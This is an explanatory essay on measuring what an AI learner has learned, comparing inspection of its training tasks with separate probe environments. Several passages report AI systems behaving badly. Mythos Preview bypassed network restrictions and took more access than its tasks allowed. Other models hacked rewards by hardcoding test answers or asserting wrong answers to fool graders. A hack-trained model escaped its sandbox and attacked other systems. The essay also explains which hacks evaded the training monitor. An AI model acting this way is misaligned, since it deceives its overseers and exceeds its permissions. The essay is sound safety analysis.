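# Measuring what a learner has learned: probe environments versus inspection of its training tasks

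## What does it mean to say that a learner has acquired a skill?

A machine-learning system acquires its abilities through practice. Its developers choose the practice material and the measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve its results. The developers therefore know what the system practised on, but they have to find out afterwards what it can do. In some recent systems, a program generates large numbers of tasks and alters them as the system gets better, so the developers do not choose the material directly.

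A "learner" here is any AI system in training, whether it plays a game, controls a robot or writes text. Suppose a developer worries that a learner has picked up a dangerous ability. The developer can examine the tasks it trained on (task inspection), or test it in a separate environment that never appeared in training (a probe environment, or probe). Both methods depend on what it means for a learner to have a skill.

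### Learning from generated tasks

Learners of this kind mostly train by reinforcement learning. The learner receives an observation of its environment, takes an action, gets a number called the reward, and then faces the situation its action produced. This repeats until the episode ends. The rule that turns observations into actions is the learner's policy, and training shifts the policy towards actions that brought in more reward than usual. Because nobody shows the learner the right actions, it has to find them by trying. As Jiang (2023) explains in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, this means it must sometimes take actions that look worse than the best it has found so far.

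A fixed set of tasks works badly for this process. The learner masters the easy tasks and stops learning from them, and it never succeeds at the hard ones, so it has no success to build on. Generating tasks at random is of limited help, because the tasks that would teach the learner something at a given moment may be rare. An automatic curriculum replaces the fixed set with a loop in which a task generator proposes tasks, the learner trains on them, and its results guide what the generator proposes next.

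Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, built such a loop for Craftax, a game of survival and combat in an endless generated world. Their program keeps an archive of past tasks with the learner's latest success rate on each. It picks a task that the learner solves at least half the time and that either has no variants yet or has variants the learner still fails more than three times in four. A language model reads the task's description and the learner's record, describes a new variant, and writes code that sets its layout, rules and goal. Variants that run without errors join the training batch, along with old tasks from the archive and a fixed 20% share of the full game. The program then adds the learner's scores to the archive. Learners trained this way scored 17% higher on average than those trained with the best earlier method,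 and won some late-game fights that earlier methods never won.

The same loop works for language models. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses, among other tasks, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The generator's settings control how many numbers there are, how large they are, the range of the target and which operations are allowed. Four numbers up to 10 with a target under 100 make a much easier puzzle than six numbers up to 100 with a target in the hundreds. The program keeps a store of promising settings, changes them slightly, adds some random ones and tracks how the model does on each. In other designs, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys, a model proposes the tasks, and it is often the same model that is being trained, in another role.

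### Regret and learnability

The generator needs a rule for deciding which tasks are worth setting. One common rule favours tasks with high regret, the gap between the best possible score on a task and the score the learner gets:

regret = best achievable score on the task − learner's score on the task

If a perfect policy would score 100 in a maze and the learner scores 70, the learner's regret there is 30. Jiang points out that an impossible task has zero regret, because the perfect policy fails it too. Choosing tasks by high regret therefore avoids filling the curriculum with impossible tasks, which could happen if the generator only looked for low scores.

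Nobody knows the best achievable score in a complicated environment, so practical systems approximate regret. One well-known method, PAIRED, trains a second learner on the same tasks and uses the difference between the two learners' scores. *PACE* (2026) argues that maximising regret in this way tends to select tasks that are currently too hard for the learner. Other approximations use a single learner's results and seem to have the opposite problem. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), two standard ones favour tasks that the learner already solves often, and so provide too little challenge.

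Where each attempt simply succeeds or fails, a generator can use learnability instead. If the learner solves a task with probability p, the task's learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest when it succeeds half the time. Faro and colleagues use a version of regret that also needs only success counts. They treat a single success as proof that the problem is solvable, so that regret is one minus the success rate, and they set it to zero if every attempt failed. With four attempts per task the two rules come out like this:

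| Successes in four attempts | Success-based regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The regret rule favours tasks the learner has only just managed, and the learnability rule favours tasks with intermediate success rates. Both rules stop prioritising a task once the learner has mastered it. A generator that uses either rule therefore favours tasks the learner cannot yet do reliably, and a long run of one type of task may mean that the learner is slow to acquire that skill.

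A learner can attempt a task in training without learning from it. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a generator plant bugs in working software and gave a language model four attempts at repairing each. Of 63 such groups of attempts, 47 were all failures, 3 were all successes, and 13 were mixed. Their training method compares attempts within a group, so the 50 groups with uniform results provided no training signal. A second, comparable model solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once. After brief training on that model's repairs, the learner began to solve three of the five failed tasks on which Liang and colleagues retested it, so it had lacked the skill but had been close to acquiring it.

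### Succeeding when it tries

A success rate of zero can mean that a task is too hard for the learner or that the learner is ignoring it. Mitsides and colleagues encountered this problem in Craftax, a game that frequently rewards small things such as eating and gathering resources. A learner could collect those rewards without ever pursuing the goal that the generator had set, and the generator could not distinguish the two cases from the success rate alone. The researchers therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the learner's recent average score in the full game.

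So a definition of skill needs to include whether the learner was trying to reach the goal. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin make this condition central to their definition. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". Philosophers call this a conditional analysis and have argued over versions of it for human abilities for more than a century. Harding and Sharadin base their version on three demands, which they illustrate with Kevin, a man who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

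Kevin has to be reliable to count as having the skill, because he could judge a single vase correctly by luck. Similarly, a program that picks every word at random has some chance of producing any given correct answer, but nobody would say it knows how to answer.

Kevin's competence is also distinct from his performance. He may do badly in poor light without losing his skill with porcelain. Language models are very sensitive to such conditions, above all to the wording of the prompt. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, stress that competence and performance can each occur without the other. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite competence by panicking. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, to avoid crediting machines with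 human-style knowledge. In one of their examples, a model must choose whether "jars" or "glow sticks" fits a gap in a sentence. The same model chooses the wrong answer when experimenters limit it to a few internal processing steps and the right one when they allow more.

Finally, Kevin's success must not be a coincidence. He may have seen these vases before and remembered the labels, or he may be sorting them by wear when the worn ones happen to be fakes. In Harding and Sharadin's machine example, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 plus 34. The answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. Researchers found that BERT, an early language model, owed much of its high score on a test of logical inference to shortcuts, such as counting a conclusion as proven when it shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when they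 wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

By the full definition, a model can do X if, given some set of background conditions (such as prompt wording and sampling settings), its output reliably succeeds across test questions whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at X. To check whether an output was directed at X, Harding and Sharadin propose changing the input. If a model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model told to say 57 fails the first half of that test. The tester then discards the outputs that were not attempts and counts successes among the rest. The tester has to fix the test for an attempt in advance, because otherwise every failure could be excused as a lack of trying. If few attempts remain, the result is weak evidence either way.

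### What trying could mean for a machine

Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for a pattern of behaviour that a certain explanation fits best, without claiming that models have a will. They acknowledge that their test cannot separate two abilities that produce identical behaviour in every condition. For some skills, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, which leaves almost no irrelevant changes for the other half of the test. They also raise a counterexample in which further training works so perfectly that a model never attempts hate speech under any prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. To address this, they suggest asking whether the model is at all likely to do anything that would lead to the result.

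Their worked examples are language models, and they leave open how to test whether a learner trained from scratch by reinforcement learning is trying. This matters here because many learners on automatic curricula are of that type. Such a learner often takes its current goal as part of its input, so a tester can set the goal and watch what it does. But the Craftax learner had a goal input too, and without the bonus it had reason to neglect the goal in favour of easier rewards.

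Trying can also be a matter of degree. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

One study estimates what a model would score on a task if it fully used its abilities, by testing the parts of the task separately and simulating how a model with those abilities would do on the whole. In one task, the model must build the tallest two-block tower it can from blocks whose heights it knows only through noisy measurements, which it may repeat as often as it likes. Most of the models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger task, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped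 only somewhat. The tests date from spring 2025 and current models may well do better, but a poor score on a composite task can still hide a good component skill.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns of the reverse confusion, in which a consistent failure is taken as evidence that the model lacks the goal when it may only reflect a lack of ability. It proposes decoding from the model's internal activity what the model represents about its surroundings and which steps it is planning. Skills could also be defined entirely by internals. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a view on which a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, even if the circuit is never active. Whether the model tries would then be irrelevant, but someone would have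 to find the circuit. The same work describes a more modest option, which is to name the set of inputs over which the model reliably shows the ability and claim nothing beyond it.

For practical purposes, a learner has a skill if it reliably succeeds at a task, under stated conditions, when directed to do it. The direction can be an instruction, a goal input or a reward, and a tester has to say which. The tester must also say which system has the skill. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, draw on Harding and Sharadin for this point and ask evaluators to record the system's exact version, settings, tools and budget. For example, a model behind a flawless content filter can still write something harmful, but the model and filter together cannot.

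### Skill and propensity

A learner's ability to do something is distinct from its propensity, which is how readily it does it unprompted. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a language model for programming, distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may show while completing them. Training often changes one without changing the other. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human feedback, the usual way of making chatbots refuse harmful requests, mostly reduces how often a model attempts the harmful thing. The model keeps the ability, and a clever prompt or a little further training can make it use that ability again.

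A propensity also differs from a skill in that it can be too strong or too weak, whereas more of a skill never hurts performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, so both earn less on average than they could, even if they can do the arithmetic.

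To measure propensity by itself, a tester has to remove the effect of ability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving a model two simulated tools that achieve the same result, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. The safe tool keeps returning errors while pressure, such as a deadline, increases. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases when the tool's name sounded harmful and in 59.3% when it sounded innocent, although the function and the warnings were the same. General capability was largely unrelated to these choices. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that propensity scores in general depend heavily on which situations the testers include, and that applies to these percentages too. Still, such a large shift from a change of name suggests that a learner's good behaviour in one setting is a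 poor guide to what it can or will do in another.

### Two definitions of an unsafe skill

An unsafe skill is one that the designers have decided the learner must not have, or must not have without further safeguards. They can say that a learner has the skill if its training tasks rewarded the forbidden behavior, or if it is able to carry out that behavior. An invented example shows how a learner can meet one of these definitions but not the other, although the two sound equivalent.

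In a hypothetical example, a simulated warehouse robot learns to bring goods to loading bays. A task generator lays out shelves, boxes, safety barriers and goals, and selects layouts by learnability. The designers impose one restriction: no task may reward moving a safety barrier, because in a real warehouse the barriers keep people out of the robot's path. In the simulator, however, barriers and boxes obey the same physics, and both slide when pushed hard enough.

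In one version of the story, the generator follows the restriction perfectly, and the robot spends its training pushing boxes out of blocked aisles. A tester then blocks an aisle with a barrier and tells the robot to clear it. The robot slides the barrier aside in 19 trials out of 20. If we judge the robot by what it can do, it plainly has an unsafe skill, even though its training tasks suggest that it has none.

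In another version, a software fault early in training lets through 200 tasks that do reward moving a barrier. The robot can barely drive in a straight line at that stage, so it fails every attempt. The learnability of those tasks stays at zero, and the generator stops producing them. A copy of the robot saved at this point (a checkpoint) cannot move a barrier however the designers direct it, so it lacks the skill even though 200 of its training tasks broke the restriction.

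The difficulties about trying also arise with a warehouse robot, which might knock a barrier aside only because it was driving through that spot to reach a loading bay. If the tester moves the barrier half a metre and the robot changes its approach to push it squarely, that is evidence of a skill; if the robot drives the same line as before and misses, the earlier success was an accident. Propensity matters too, because a robot that always takes the detour round a barrier may still be able to push it, and may do so when the detour is blocked.

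Restricting a robot's training tasks is useful because designers control the task generator directly and can check its output without running the robot. But this check only shows whether they trained the robot as they meant to. Someone standing behind the barrier needs to know whether the robot can move it, so for that purpose the skill should be defined by ability. That definition is more work for the designers, who have to specify the floor, the weight of the barrier, and how many trials out of twenty the robot must succeed in.

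## What can be learned by inspecting the training tasks?

The designers of the warehouse robot can check their restriction by keeping every task the generator produces and searching for any that reward moving a barrier. Companies that train language models do the same on a much larger scale. They record and label the tasks, work out which situations the learner met, and act on what they find.

### How an inspection works

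The record has to be detailed enough to rebuild each task. For the robot, that means the layout, the reward rule, the version of the generator and the random numbers it used. The record should also include the robot's results. In the earlier software fault example, a list of tasks would show that 200 of them violated the restriction, but only the results would show that the robot failed all 200.

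The designers then label each task as allowed or forbidden. The easiest way is to write a rule, such as a short program that searches every reward formula for terms that depend on a barrier's position. But suppose a task rewards the robot only for reaching a loading bay, and a barrier blocks the only route there. The robot has to move the barrier to earn the reward, even though the formula doesn't mention barriers. The designers can catch this with a rule only if they think to check for a clear route. A language model can read the task's code and answer a broader question, such as whether moving a barrier would help to earn the reward, so it may catch cases that nobody wrote a rule for. It also makes mistakes, so people have to review a sample of its labels, including some of the tasks it labels as allowed.

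Labels describe what a task offers, but a learner may experience only part of that. The robot might never go near a barrier at the far end of the warehouse, or it might bump into barriers hundreds of times while looking for a box, even though it gets no reward for this. So the inspector also needs to measure coverage, meaning which situations the learner has been in and what it did there.

A method called CENIE offers one way to do this. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, developed it to help task generators choose unfamiliar tasks. They argue against comparing tasks by their settings, because the same settings can produce many different environments in which a learner behaves differently. CENIE compares the learner's experiences instead. It stores pairs of situation and action from recent training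 and fits a Gaussian mixture to them, which is a statistical model that describes the pairs as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The learner then tries a new task, and the program calculates how well its new pairs fit the old clusters:

novelty = −(average of log p(x) over all pairs x from the new task)

Here p(x) is the density the fitted model assigns to the pair x. This density is high where past experience was plentiful. Using natural logarithms, a task's novelty is about 2.3 if every pair in it has a density of 0.1, and about 6.9 if every pair has a density of 0.001.

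Teoh and colleagues added this score to two existing curriculum methods for a simulated two-legged walker. Coverage rose from 43.4% to 55.3% with one method and from 42.5% to 47.6% with the other. To measure coverage, they projected the recorded pairs onto a two-dimensional map, divided it into cells and counted the cells each learner reached. The percentages are useful for comparing methods, but they don't measure the share of everything that could happen to the walker.

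A safety inspector could use the same measure to look for familiar behaviour instead of new behaviour. The inspector would steer the robot into a barrier, record the state-action pairs, and calculate how unfamiliar they are. A low novelty score would suggest that the robot has had relevant practice. CENIE would need changes, because it keeps only a fixed amount of recent experience and the robot may retain a skill from much earlier. The score also depends on how the record describes objects. Pushing a barrier looks much like pushing a box if the record gives only their size, weight and position. If it also gives each object's type, the same push may look unfamiliar, and the inspector may wrongly conclude that the robot has never practised anything like it.

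When designers find a faulty task, they can block it before the learner sees it, repair its reward, or remove it from the archive so that the generator stops making variants. If the learner has already trained on the task, these fixes don't undo what it learned, so the designers have to retrain the learner or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### Screening and monitoring at Anthropic

The most detailed public account of this work at a leading company is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used this language model internally and released it to a small group of customers. It trained the model partly by reinforcement learning in many environments, each with its own task and reward. One of the company's main concerns was reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. For example, a model may write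 the expected test answers into a program instead of making the program calculate them.

Before training, Anthropic screened the environments for exploitable rewards and for instructions that did not match the reward. It found and fixed many faults, but it has not measured what share the screening catches. It acknowledges that the model trained on some faulty environments that the screening missed.

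Anthropic also separately checked for incentives to seek power. It gave an early version of Mythos Preview details of how each environment worked and asked it to score, out of 100, whether the environment rewarded goals that reached far beyond the task and whether gaining resources or influence would help earn a high reward. No environment scored above 18. Staff reviewed every environment that scored above 5, and the 0.3% for which the scoring process kept failing, and found nothing concerning. This is good evidence that no environment openly rewarded power-seeking, but it depends on the model's judgement, and Anthropic says it has no precise definition of a suitably narrow task to check against. A stronger test would include a few environments known to reward power-seeking, to see how high they score.

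Anthropic monitored episodes during training, which can reveal exploits that nobody foresaw when reading the task. It tested a key component of this monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component flagged about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as severe. That figure covers only hacks Anthropic already knew about, so it may not hold for all cheating.

In some of the hacks the monitor missed, the model completed only the graded part of the task. In another, it stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. The monitor classified one attempted exploit as merely inefficient tool use, and it passed another because the instructions had described the behaviour as permissible. Several of these look like ordinary poor work, and a reader of the transcript would need to know the right answer or the grading scheme to recognise them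 as cheating.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, published alongside the model, reports findings from several hundred thousand training transcripts. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. In about 0.05% of episodes, Mythos Preview tried to get round network restrictions to download data that would shortcut its task, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. In about 0.2%, it responded to an obstacle by gaining more access than the task allowed, for instance by reaching a command line from a restricted graphical interface. These behaviours were rare, but they are relevant to judging the model's skill because roughly one in five attempts to bypass the network restrictions worked. This doesn't establish a reliable skill, but testers can use it to decide what to look for.

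An inspector who reads only task descriptions and reward rules could easily miss a fault in the software that connects them. For example, a technical error let the code that calculated rewards read the model's written reasoning in about 8% of episodes, which might teach a model to disguise that reasoning. The same error had affected the training of two earlier models.

Anthropic's August update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reports that by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and that a person had to rule on each one the automated review flagged. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During that month it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.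 It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The screening that Anthropic described in April had therefore left many faults in place.

Watching the learner sometimes exposed problems that reading the tasks had not. In February, Mythos Preview began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit carried over from environments that did mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the habit appeared.

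An experiment described in the August update suggests that such faults are worth finding. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. An inspector could have found the 80 faulty environments in advance, but would have had difficulty predicting the attacks from them.

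### Problems that leave signs in the data

Anthropic's April report distinguishes sources of bad behaviour that leave signs in post-training data from those that don't. Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, when a language model first learns from a huge collection of text.

| Source | How the problem arises | Signs in post-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Training rewards the bad behaviour itself | Yes |
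| Emergent | Training rewards one fault, and the model develops different and possibly worse ones | Yes, the original fault |
| Pretraining | The model learns the behaviour from its initial text, and later training fails to suppress it | No |
| Proxy | Each example is harmless, but together they teach the wrong lesson | No |
| Deceptive | The model hides its aims and behaves well while it is in training | No |

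The list is about how a model is inclined to behave, but much of it also applies to skills. The robot that learned to move barriers by pushing boxes is most like the proxy case, because each of its tasks was harmless.

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions to get round obstacles when Anthropic's staff used them. Anthropic had already seen loosely similar reward hacks while monitoring training, but could not tell how they would carry over to real use. It now attributes the behaviour mainly to accidental generalisation, and would not expect the training data to contain direct evidence of this.

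Anthropic nevertheless rates the protection from its training process as moderately strong. It argues that, at the model's level of capability, the most concerning problems would leave signs. It expects problems from pretraining or from unbalanced examples to appear only in particular contexts, without a consistent plan behind them. That may be a fair argument about a model's aims, but it is less reassuring about skills, since a model can acquire a dangerous skill without any plan to use it, and a user can then direct it to use that skill.

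### Filtering knowledge out of the training data

The best results for inspection come from pretraining, where developers can remove a subject before the model learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons, using relatively harmless questions about virology and laboratory methods as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. Their experiment is unusually informative because they trained models from scratch with and without the material, and kept the design and the amount of training the same. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

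The filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject, and flagged documents that contained enough of them. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then checked the flagged documents and released the harmless ones. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

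The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on a version of the biology test in which they could not compare the possible answers. This version mattered because always picking the longest answer on the original multiple-choice test scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on biology papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the main alternative safeguard in the study. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, while the models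 with the alternative safeguard had it and were only suppressing it.

However, 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack would cost less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the data to be harder, and note that the biology dataset and related tests cost over $200,000 to create. Filtered models also answered biology questions well when given a summary of a paper that contained the answer. A model that can search the web may therefore be able to do things that inspecting its training data would not suggest.

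### The contrary result for gpt-oss

OpenAI had much less success with filtering in gpt-oss, a model whose parameters it released for anyone to download in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company reused an older model's filters for hazardous material and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. They then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had performed similarly on general tests but whose biology data had not been cut this way. They trained both models to stop refusing dangerous questions and expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

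This comparison is weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models and may differ in relevant ways besides their biology data. The filtering was also less thorough. If a fact appears in a thousand documents, a model that sees five hundred of them can still learn it. The gpt-oss result is good evidence that reducing the material on a subject may achieve little, but it doesn't show that a thorough filter would fail. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the effect may depend on how developers filter the data, and complain that companies publish too little about their filters to allow a precise comparison.

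A model can learn part of a skill even when the training data has been thoroughly filtered to prevent it. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict missing pieces of protein sequences, some on unfiltered data and some on data without any proteins labelled as viral. They then had the models rank mutations by their effect on viral proteins, and measured how well the rankings agreed with laboratory results (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, agreement rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071, more than a third as much, for the filtered ones.

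The effect also varied greatly between virus families. In the largest model, filtering lowered agreement by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The model may be able to infer much of what it needs for some viruses from other proteins. It may also be that the unfiltered model was already poor on some families, since filtering tended to most reduce performance at predicting missing pieces where the unfiltered model had performed best. In either case, knowing that the developers removed all viral proteins would be a poor way to predict which viruses the model could handle. Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance and cost about $80 at most.

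### Where inspection works best

These results partly support the idea that inspection suits skills that depend on rare, identifiable knowledge. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts, which a model can learn from only a small share of its training documents. They suspect it fails for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which a model can learn without any particular document. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and found that these were not consistently harder to corrupt than models trained on unfiltered data.

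A topic's rarity in the training data isn't enough to make filtering work. Casper and colleagues' review finds that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for niche topics within a field, even though niche topics are rarer. A likely reason is that a model can often reconstruct narrow knowledge from the rest of the field, so the filter has to remove the surrounding material too. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* did this, but it also discarded many harmless documents. For a skill such as computer hacking, the surrounding material includes much of what a model needs to defend computers, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

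Inspection is most reliable when a skill requires specific information that the inspector can recognise and that the learner cannot work out from other material or look up. Suppose the warehouse barriers had locks, and the robot needed a twelve-digit code to open them. The designers could search every task for the code, and if it appeared nowhere, they could be fairly confident that the robot had not learned to open a barrier. They could no longer be confident if someone taped the code to the wall where the robot's camera could read it. The actual barriers have no locks, and the robot can move them with the same push it has practised on thousands of boxes.

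## How do learners acquire skills that no task was meant to teach?

The warehouse robot could move barriers because it had practised the same push on boxes. Moving barriers was an incidental skill, one that a learner acquires although nobody designed a task to teach it. Researchers have found incidental skills in game-playing agents, image generators and language models. Some come from competition with other learners and some from flaws in the environment. Others appear when harmless pieces of training material combine, or when a dangerous skill improves along with a learner's general ability.

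### Competition between learners

In a well-known early experiment at OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with random walls and rooms, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game, or episode, lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the rewards at each step were:

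hiders' reward = +1 if every hider is out of sight, −1 if a seeker can see any of them

seekers' reward = −(hiders' reward)

Apart from a penalty for straying too far outside the arena, this was the whole reward. It did not mention boxes or ramps. The agents nevertheless went through six stages of strategy, most of which depended on moving objects:

| Stage | New strategy | Total episodes so far (approximate) |
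|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Seekers chase, hiders run away | From the start |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp against the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | 380 million |
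| 6. Surf defence | Hiders also lock the spare boxes before they build | 458 million |

The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from Baker and colleagues. Elsewhere, Baker and colleagues give a higher figure of 132 million episodes for their standard model to reach ramp defence.

Each stage arose because one team's success changed the problem for the other. At first a seeker could do well by running, but this stopped earning reward once the hiders started to sit in locked forts. A seeker that happened to push a ramp against a fort and climb it did get a reward, so training made that behaviour more common. Forts with ramps nearby then became unsafe, which gave the hiders a reason to deal with the ramps. The opponents made the tasks harder here, whereas most automatic curricula use a task generator to do so. All the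 agents also shared one policy, so the same system learned both to build forts and to break into them.

Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because it seemed to remove the seekers' only tool. No new strategy appeared for about 270 million episodes, and then two more did. Anyone who had listed the agents' skills after 300 million episodes could reasonably have thought the list was complete.

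An inspector who read the tasks would have found the same reward rule and the same kinds of layout throughout training. Only the opponent changed, so a useful record of the tasks would have had to include a saved copy of the opposing team for each period. Statistics on the agents' behaviour would have helped identify some stages. The seekers moved ramps noticeably more once they had learned to use them, but box surfing increased the movement of boxes only slightly. Rewards were also an unreliable measure of what the agents had learned. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to defend against surfing, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box.

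Which skills appeared depended on more than the rules of the game. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls but left everything else random, the agents reached only four stages. With no walls and one agent per team, they reached two. The amount of experience used in each training update also mattered. The standard setting was 64,000 short stretches of play, and agents trained with 16,000 or fewer never reached ramp defence. An inspector would therefore have needed to know the tasks, the training settings and how each setting affects what agents learn.

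In a variant of the game, seekers earned reward for collecting food, and hiders lost reward whenever a seeker collected it. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation period to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers had been penalising hiders for going near the walls only after the preparation period. When they extended the penalty to the whole episode, the hiders learned to stay in the middle of the arena and push the seekers into the corner with a long box, though this took roughly twice as much training.

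Something similar could happen in the warehouse if two robots competed to deliver goods and the designers rewarded only deliveries. One robot might learn to drag a safety barrier across its rival's route. Inspecting the training tasks might not reveal this skill, because no reward formula would mention barriers and every layout might start with a clear route.

Some researchers thought the hide-and-seek result was unremarkable. Wojciech Jaśkowski, who worked at a Swiss AI company, told Quanta Magazine that it was hardly surprising after what agents had done in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. If he is right, competition was already known by 2019 to produce unplanned skills, and designers who train learners against each other should expect such skills.

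### Flaws in the environment

Box surfing depended on a flaw in the simulation as well as a rival. An agent could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, and grabbing a box attached the agent to it. An agent standing on a box could therefore hold on and move both itself and the box. The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, but the hiders had only locked the ramps in place, so a seeker could still bring a box to a ramp and climb on.

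Baker and colleagues list this among several exploits of small inaccuracies in their environment. Some hiders shielded themselves with boxes while fleeing the arena, and some agents exploited errors in the physics simulation. OpenAI acknowledges in *Emergent tool use*, its account of the project, that it had not known the environment allowed some of the strategies.

An inspector could have read the movement code but would have struggled to predict box surfing from it. The rule that lets an agent push itself in mid-air looks like a harmless simplification, and the inspector would also have had to consider that locked ramps still work as ramps, that an agent can grab the box it is standing on, and that a seeker would gain from seeing over walls. Watching the games would have been much easier, because a seeker gliding across the arena on a box is hard to miss. Once someone has seen the trick,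 it is also easy to write a rule that detects it.

A skill that depends on a fault in a simulator may not work anywhere else. Nobody can stand on a real crate and move it by pushing on themselves. If the warehouse simulator failed to register fast collisions, the robot might learn to drive straight through barriers at full speed. A real robot that tried this would be dangerous, but it would crash into the barrier instead of passing through it. Language models are different because much of the software they train with resembles the software they later work on. A model that has learned to write the expected test answers into a program can do the same outside training.

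### Harmless material in combination

Researchers can use image generators to test whether a learner can acquire an unsafe skill from material with no unsafe examples. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) started with 7.94 million captioned pictures. A safety classifier flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) for violence, nudity, self-harm or one of six other categories. The researchers removed the flagged pictures, trained a generator from scratch on the rest, and gave it 1,000 innocent prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones designed to draw out unsafe images.

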